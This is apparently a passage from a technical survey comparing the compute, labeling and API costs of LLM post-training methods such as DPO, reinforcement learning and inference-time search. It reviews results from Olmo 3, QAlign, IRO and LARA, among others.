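The most detailed public accounts are of the training of Olmo 3, which has a Think version that reasons at length before answering and an Instruct version that answers directly. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) lists the GPU-hours for each stage of the final runs. For the 32-billion-parameter models, pretraining and its extensions took about 1.1 million GPU-hours. Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples, which both versions share, took another 18,070 GPU-hours.

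| Later stage, 32B model | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Further supervised fine-tuning | none | 647 |
| DPO | 661 | 775 |
| Reinforcement learning, updating the policy | 27,400 | 2,853 |
| Reinforcement learning, generating responses | 68,500 | 2,853 |

Reinforcement learning took 7 times as many GPU-hours as DPO for Instruct and 145 times as many for Think. At $2 an hour, Think's DPO stage cost about $1,300 and its reinforcement learning about $192,000. The two versions differ mostly because Think's trainer processed 18.7 billion tokens and Instruct's processed 564 million. Even with asynchronous training, the GPUs that updated Think's policy were idle about 75% of the time.

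The DPO figures don't include generating the responses. For Think, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model generated the chosen responses and a 0.6-billion-parameter one generated the rejected responses. The project used about 4.9 million GPU-hours to generate data on AMD hardware, which isn't directly comparable with the H100s. Morrison and colleagues don't break this total down into fine-tuning, DPO and prompt filtering for reinforcement learning.

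DPO's relative compute advantage over reinforcement learning shrinks when development, including failed runs and tuning, is counted. Across all the Olmo 3 models, the final DPO runs used 1,947 GPU-hours and the final reinforcement learning runs used about 115,000, a ratio of 59. With development included, the totals are 67,269 and about 1.4 million, a ratio of 21. Development made up 97% of DPO's compute, compared with 82% for the whole project. Morrison and colleagues cite a separate estimate, based on financial disclosures, that final runs account for only 10% to 23% of research and development compute at three major AI companies.

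Olmo 3 combined DPO and reinforcement learning. In a test on the 7-billion-parameter Think model, supervised fine-tuning alone averaged 70.1 across ten benchmarks. Adding only DPO raised the average to 72.7, adding only 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning raised it to 71.9, and adding DPO followed by reinforcement learning raised it to 74.1. Each result comes from one run, so the gap between 72.7 and 71.9 is weak evidence that DPO alone is better than reinforcement learning alone, but DPO was clearly worth running as a first stage.

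After the first release, Ettinger and colleagues continued the larger model's best reinforcement learning run for 21 more days on 224 GPUs, and its score on IFBench, a test of precise instruction following, rose from 47.6 to 68.1. If every GPU ran throughout, the extension alone took about 113,000 GPU-hours. That is more than Morrison and colleagues list for all of Think's reinforcement learning, so the two reports must count hours differently or cover different parts of the run.

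Supervised fine-tuning can take much more compute than reinforcement learning. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports about 17,200 GPU-hours for supervised fine-tuning and 763 for a 40-step reinforcement learning run, excluding discarded runs. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), a single run took up to five days on eight A100 GPUs, or 960 GPU-hours, and the whole study took over a million GPU-hours.

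### What more reinforcement learning compute buys

A team needs some way to predict whether a longer run will be worth its cost. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on this question, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model on math problems. They fitted the pass rate R after C GPU-hours with an S-shaped curve:

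R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, a run reaches 80% of the possible gain at four times C_mid and 90% at nine times, so going from 80% to 90% takes more compute than reaching 80%.

A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the result at 100,000. Higher numerical precision in the model's last layer raised the performance ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, and the choice of loss also affected it. Other design choices, such as how to normalize advantages, mainly changed how quickly a run approached the ceiling. Asynchronous training with in-flight updates reached about the same ceiling as generating responses in large batches, but with considerably less compute. It worked best when the trainer could get at most eight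 updates ahead of the generators.

Some methods that led at small compute budgets fell behind at large ones, so a team can pick the wrong method from a short trial unless it also estimates how performance changes with compute. Model size also matters. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that a much larger mixture-of-experts model overtook an 8-billion-parameter model after using one-sixth as much reinforcement learning compute.

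The ceiling is harder to establish than the short-term trend. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted results from Qwen3-14B with an S-shaped curve and with a line that has no ceiling, straight in the logarithm of compute. Both fitted well over the range of the experiments. The cost per step also rose as responses grew longer during training, so a budget based on the first few steps would be too low.

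For comparison, Khatri and colleagues put the reinforcement learning of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute.

### Stopping weak candidates early

Best-of-16 discards fifteen of the sixteen responses it generates. Early rejection scores the candidates partway through and stops the weakest. A search that generates a quarter of each of 16 responses, then finishes only the best 4, generates 7L tokens instead of 16L. Including the partial scores, each answer takes about 30PL of compute instead of 64PL, which raises the break-even point with GRPO from 155,000 answers to about 343,000.

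In one example from *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (2024), stopping every candidate whose early score was below the eventual winner's would have saved about 85.5% of the tokens without changing the answer. That threshold is known only in hindsight, so the practical method has to estimate which candidates to drop. It can discard the best response if the opening scores badly, and reward models often score openings inaccurately.

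Newer methods aim to reduce computation with less risk. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) deals with searches that keep the best k candidates after each step. Its system extends promising candidates before all the scores are in. It stops working on a candidate as soon as k finished candidates have higher scores, because that candidate can't survive the step. This doesn't change which candidates the search selects. *Breaking the Reward Barrier* (2026) ends a tree search when the leading answer has more support than the runner-up by a large enough margin. This suits problems where most answers, and an even higher share of the correct ones, appear before the search reaches its deepest branches.

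Search also makes the user wait. Best-of-16 can generate its candidates in parallel, but the answer isn't ready until the slowest candidate has finished and the verifier has scored them all, whereas an ordinary chatbot can show its first words almost at once. Methods that select one chunk at a time can display each chunk after choosing it.

### Labels, API fees and fine-tuning prices

Labels can cost more than computation. If a person takes two minutes to compare two responses and earns $20 an hour, 30,000 comparisons cost $20,000. Using a judging model instead would cost about $150, if it reads 1,200 tokens and writes 200 for each pair at GPT-5.3-Codex's rates of $1.75 per million input tokens and $14 per million output tokens (OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list). Running DPO once over those pairs, with an 8-billion-parameter model and 500-token responses, would take little more than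 one GPU-hour at 40% of peak speed.

Labeling preference pairs costs the same whether they are used for DPO or to train a reward model for RLHF or search. Another round of human comparisons costs as much as the first.

For agents that use outside services, sampling also incurs fees. Zhou and colleagues spent about $350 on web searches during 50 steps of GRPO, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. They estimate that search fees exceeded $2,900 for WebExplorer and $4,300 for DeepDive, two other agents trained online. They put the search fees for their own offline training at zero, but the agents that produced its training examples also searched the live web. Offline training therefore avoids repeated fees but not the initial fees for collecting examples.

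Commercial fine-tuning prices reflect the same difference between fixed and fresh data. According to its *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API*, OpenAI charges for supervised and preference fine-tuning by the number of tokens in the dataset, which a customer can count in advance. For reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini, it charges $100 per hour of training, so the bill depends on how long the run takes. Techzine reports that waiting time is free but that customers pay separately if an OpenAI model grades the responses. OpenAI has since closed its fine-tuning platform to new users, so new customers have to use another provider or an open model.

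## Can search at answer time replace training?

Whether search can replace training also depends on the quality of its answers. In direct comparisons, search has often matched or beaten DPO by generating many candidates for each answer. Only one comparison below includes full RLHF, and in that one RLHF did better than search.

The table lists the setups. IRO comes from *Aligning Frozen LLMs by Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), and LARA comes from *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*.

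| Search method | Base model | Verifier | Task | Candidates per answer | Compute matched? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAlign (2025) | Tülu 3 8B before preference training | 8B reward model | Five benchmarks | 1,024 | Equal samples, but DPO's training not counted |
| Weak-to-strong search (2024) | GPT-2 Large and XL, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B | Tuned and untuned GPT-2, 0.1B each | Positive movie reviews, summaries | 16 | No |
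| IRO (2025) | Pythia 1B and 6.9B | 1B value networks and reward model | Summaries | 16 | No |
| AdaSearch (2025) | Mistral 7B and seven others | Scorers of 0.07B to 7B | Harmlessness, movie reviews, math | Same budget as best-of-30 | Equal for AdaSearch and best-of-N |
| LARA (2026) | Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 3B | Reward model and cost model | Helpful and harmless answers | 20 | No |

### QAlign against DPO

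Faria and Smith started from the open model Tülu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning but before preference training. The model's developers had also released a version trained with DPO on 271,000 preference pairs, and a reward model trained on the same data. QAlign used that reward model to guide its search with the supervised fine-tuned model. The DPO model also generated 1,024 samples per question, and a majority vote decided its answer. The table gives scores in percent.

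| Benchmark | Best-of-N, no DPO | Majority vote, no DPO | QAlign, no DPO | Majority vote, DPO model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 31.6 | 49.4 | 58.0 | 55.8 |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 74.3 | 86.3 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| TruthfulQA (misleading questions) | 45.3 | 43.7 | 51.5 | 45.4 |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 57.1 | 59.4 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 59.3 | 72.6 | 75.4 | 76.2 |
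| Average | 53.5 | 62.3 | 67.1 | 65.6 |

QAlign's average lead over DPO comes mostly from TruthfulQA. On the other four benchmarks, their averages differ by only 0.3 points. The choice of search method mattered much more. Best-of-N did worse than a majority vote that ignored the reward model, which suggests that 1,024 samples were far too many for this verifier.

QAlign keeps part of each previous response, so it generates about half as many tokens as the DPO model for the same number of samples. But the DPO model made fewer errors with small budgets, and QAlign overtook it only after many more samples. DPO training took about 1.75 × 10¹⁹ operations. If responses average 500 tokens, QAlign uses that much compute to produce roughly 2,100 answers.

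### Training a guide instead of the policy

Weak-to-strong search trains only a small model. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues used DPO to tune a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, then used it to steer models up to 65 times larger. In the summarization test, the steered models did nearly as well as the same large models fine-tuned directly. A gold reward model supplied the preferences and scored the results. The AlpacaEval 2 gains described earlier were not compared with direct fine-tuning, because Zhou and colleagues couldn't reproduce the small models' training on the large ones.

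IRO, short for Iterative Reweight-then-Optimize, also leaves the policy frozen but trains new guides in rounds:

1. Sample responses from the frozen model and score them with a reward model.
2. Train a value network to predict the final score from unfinished text.
3. Use the network to guide a search, then train another value network on the responses that the search finds.

After t rounds, the search aims for a policy proportional to

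π_base · exp(V₀/β₀ + V₁/β₁ + … + V_{t−1}/β_{t−1})

where each V is a value network's prediction for the text so far. Each round improves on the last, as in reinforcement learning, but the improvement is stored in a new network instead of the policy's weights.

Zhang and colleagues tested IRO on AlpacaEval 2 against GPT-4's responses. These are the length-adjusted win rates:

| Method | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Llama-3-70B-Instruct |
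|---|---|---|
| No search | 30.7% | 43.1% |
| Best-of-16 | 39.6% | 47.5% |
| IRO, one value network | 41.1% | 49.0% |
| IRO, two | 42.2% | 49.8% |
| IRO, three | 43.1% | 49.8% |

The paper's abstract gives 43.8% for the smaller model, slightly more than its detailed results. Either way, best-of-16 accounts for most of the improvement. In theory, if IRO had perfect value networks and chose among 16 candidates for each of four chunks, best-of-N would need 4,096 times as many tokens to have the same chance of finding the best response. IRO's lead of 3.5 points at an equal token budget suggests that its real value networks are far from perfect.

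Even with a frozen policy, the system still needs training. With three rounds, the 8-billion-parameter model needs three value networks and a reward model, each with 7 billion parameters, to produce each answer. The value networks also need enough training data. On a 200-prompt subset, search with one value network won 48.6% of comparisons with best-of-16 when the network was trained on 1,024 examples, and 59.9% when it was trained on 8,192.

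These AlpacaEval results don't include a DPO-trained model. Zhang and colleagues compared IRO with DPO on summaries, where IRO's win rate against human-written references was 14 points higher than DPO's for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and 2 points higher for the 6.9-billion-parameter one. With only 300 test posts, the 2-point lead could easily be due to chance.

Quamar and colleagues report that AdaSearch improved Mistral 7B's results on writing positive movie reviews by more than 33% compared with supervised fine-tuning. This comparison is a weaker test of whether search can replace preference training, because supervised fine-tuning imitates examples without using the scorer that guides the search.

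### Best-of-N with a safety limit

A developer may want the most helpful answers that keep average harm below a limit. To do this, LARA scores each response as r − λc, where r is its helpfulness reward, c its harm cost and λ the weight on harm. If one response has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and another has a reward of 2 and a cost of −1, the first scores higher at λ = 0 (3 to 2), but the second scores higher at λ = 0.6 (2.6 to 1.8).

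The developer can find λ without retraining the model. At the optimum of the KL-penalized objective, a larger λ never increases the average cost, so a binary search can find the smallest value that meets the limit. The July 2026 experiments used 2,000 calibration prompts with 20 responses each. The guarantee covers only the average, so many harmless answers can offset a few very harmful ones.

The experiments compared best-of-20 with Safe-RLHF, which uses reinforcement learning under the same kind of limit, and SafeDPO, which trains directly on preference pairs. On Llama 3.2 3B, separate reward and cost models rated best-of-20 more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless. Safe-RLHF had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4o-mini also ranked Safe-RLHF first, and rated best-of-20 and SafeDPO about equal.

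However, GPT-4o-mini's ratings barely changed with λ. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* attributes this to the judge not separating helpfulness from harmlessness. The correlation between its two ratings was 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate reward and cost models. This explanation is plausible, but it means its ratings provide no evidence that choosing λ carefully improved the answers.

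A stricter limit shows how much search can achieve with a given base model. These results are for Llama 3.2 3B with best-of-20, and a lower cost means a safer response.

| Highest average cost allowed | λ needed | Average cost reached |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.4 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | No solution | – |

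At λ = 17.4, search picks the safest candidate with almost no regard to helpfulness. Raising λ further can't help, because the model doesn't produce enough safer responses. Training can in principle go further, since it changes which responses the model produces.

### What search gives up and what it gains

Training on one prompt can also improve answers to later prompts. Suppose a useful way of answering appears in one response out of 10,000. Best-of-16 has a 0.16% chance of sampling it for any given user, and that chance never increases. A GRPO run with eight responses to each of 100,000 prompts would sample it about 80 times, even if the model didn't improve during the run. If the verifier rewards it, each of those samples can make it more likely on later prompts.

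Search also needs a verifier that works on every user's prompt. In a separate test, Faria and Smith trained a reward model on GSM8K, then tested it on versions of the problems with different numbers and irrelevant details. Performance fell more for best-of-N and a vote weighted by reward than for an ordinary majority vote, which doesn't use the reward model. With enough compute, QAlign did about as well as the ordinary vote.

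The delay can be a bigger problem than the compute. QAlign has to make its revisions one after another, so 1,024 revisions of a 500-token response, each rewriting about half of it, take about 21 minutes at 200 tokens per second. Best-of-1,024 can generate all its candidates in parallel in a few seconds, but this takes much more hardware. Token-level search can also be slow. Zhang and colleagues left CARDS out of their AlpacaEval tests because generating long responses took too much time.

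Search makes it easy to change the preferences. With LARA, a children's education service could use the same model as a tool for security researchers, but with a larger λ. A service could even choose a different λ for each user. Training would usually require a separate model for each setting. A completely new preference still needs a verifier that can recognize it, so search doesn't remove the need for preference data.

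Search can also work with models whose weights are closed. QAlign needs only an API that can continue a partial response, though Faria and Smith tested it only on open models. Zhou and colleagues steered a closed model, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, but used chunks of 100 tokens because the API had to reprocess the text on every call. For one 500-token response, five-token chunks would require reprocessing about 25,000 tokens of earlier output, compared with 1,000 for 100-token chunks.

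### Turning search into training

A developer can avoid the extra compute of searching at answer time by training the model to produce the search's results directly. The simplest way is to sample N responses to each training prompt, keep the best one, and use the kept responses for supervised fine-tuning. By the previous section's counts, doing this once with N = 16 and 100,000 prompts takes 7 million PL operations, fewer than the GRPO example. The trained model then needs only one sample per answer.

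The gains from fine-tuning on the best samples can also build up over several rounds. If fine-tuning reproduced best-of-4 exactly, best-of-4 from the new model would equal best-of-16 from the original. Five rounds would equal best-of-1,024, with only 20 samples per prompt across all rounds. Real training falls short of this because the model has to generalize from a limited number of selected responses to new prompts. Without search at answer time, the verifier also no longer checks the answer each user receives.

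Fine-tuning only on the winning responses discards any information in the others. DPO can use some of that information by pairing the best response with the worst. In Swamy and colleagues' summarization experiment, one round of DPO on such pairs more than doubled the smaller model's win rate, with no search at answer time.

A developer can also train the model to match the whole best-of-N distribution. For long texts, Faria and Smith give the probability of a response as approximately

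N · π_ref(y|x) · F(y)^(N−1)

where F(y) is the share of the reference model's responses that score lower. This is the optimum of the shared objective with a reward of (N − 1) · log F(y) and β = 1, so reinforcement learning can aim for it. With N = 16, a response at the 99th percentile should become about 14 times as likely, while a median response should become 2,000 times less likely.

This approach, called best-of-N distillation, uses every response and, like best-of-N, ignores the size of reward differences. But estimating F takes many samples. With only 16 reference samples, a response at the 95th percentile outscores them all 44% of the time, so it often gets the same estimate as one at the 99th.

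The two kinds of training also lead to different errors when the model can't match the best-of-N distribution. Fine-tuning on winners penalizes the model for giving low probability to responses best-of-N would return, so it tends to preserve variety but can leave some poor responses likely. Reinforcement learning penalizes the model for writing responses best-of-N would rarely return, so the model may settle on a few good responses and drop the rest.

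Tree search can provide training data for individual steps. Suppose a search tries two next steps in a math solution and completes the solution eight times from each. If six completions from one step and one from the other reach the correct answer, the steps form a preference pair. Both steps follow the same partial solution, so the pair shows which step was better, but labeling it took 16 completions. After training on such pairs, the model tends to choose better steps but no longer compares several branches before choosing one.

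*Language Models as Implicit Tree Search* trains a second language model alongside DPO to imitate an AlphaZero-like search. In theory, the second model's behavior approaches that of the search, without a separate reward or value network. The method outperformed DPO variants on human preferences and outperformed language models that use explicit tree search on math and planning. However, it keeps the second model, so the system is not a single policy.

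### Adding search to a trained model

Developers can also use search with a model that has already had preference training. Quamar and colleagues tested this on two versions of Llama-3.1-8B from the Tülu 3 project, one with supervised fine-tuning only and one with DPO as well. The table gives each version's win rate with search against its own answers without search.

| Task | Best-of-30, before DPO | Best-of-30, after DPO | AdaSearch, before DPO | AdaSearch, after DPO |
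|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 69.3% | 61.7% | 76.8% | 73.2% |
| Harmful questions | 82.9% | 76.9% | 87.9% | 84.5% |
| Positive movie reviews | 89.2% | 72.6% | 90.0% | 73.7% |
| Grade-school math | 84.0% | 82.0% | 89.7% | 85.7% |

Search still helped after DPO, but by less on every task. The gains may have been smaller because the DPO model's answers without search were harder to beat, so they don't show that the DPO model with search was worse.

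Smaller gains from search are expected if training has already found some of the same improvements. Suppose the original model's rewards follow a bell curve and training reproduces best-of-16 exactly. Training then raises the average reward by 1.77 standard deviations. Applying best-of-16 to the trained model is equivalent to applying best-of-256 to the original, which adds about another 1.05 standard deviations.

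Combining training and search also reduces variety. In the example with responses A, B and C, training at β = 1 and then searching at β = 1 gives the same distribution as using β = 0.5 on the original model. The chance that four users all get the same response is 7% for the original model, 9% after training and 41% after both. The loss of variety matters for tasks such as brainstorming and leaves later searches with fewer distinct candidates. If training and search use the same reward model, combining them also compounds that model's errors.

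Even with an accurate verifier, training can make search much more effective, as PPO did in the CodeContests experiment. In the same experiment, DPO on stored programs reduced the number of problems the search solved to zero.
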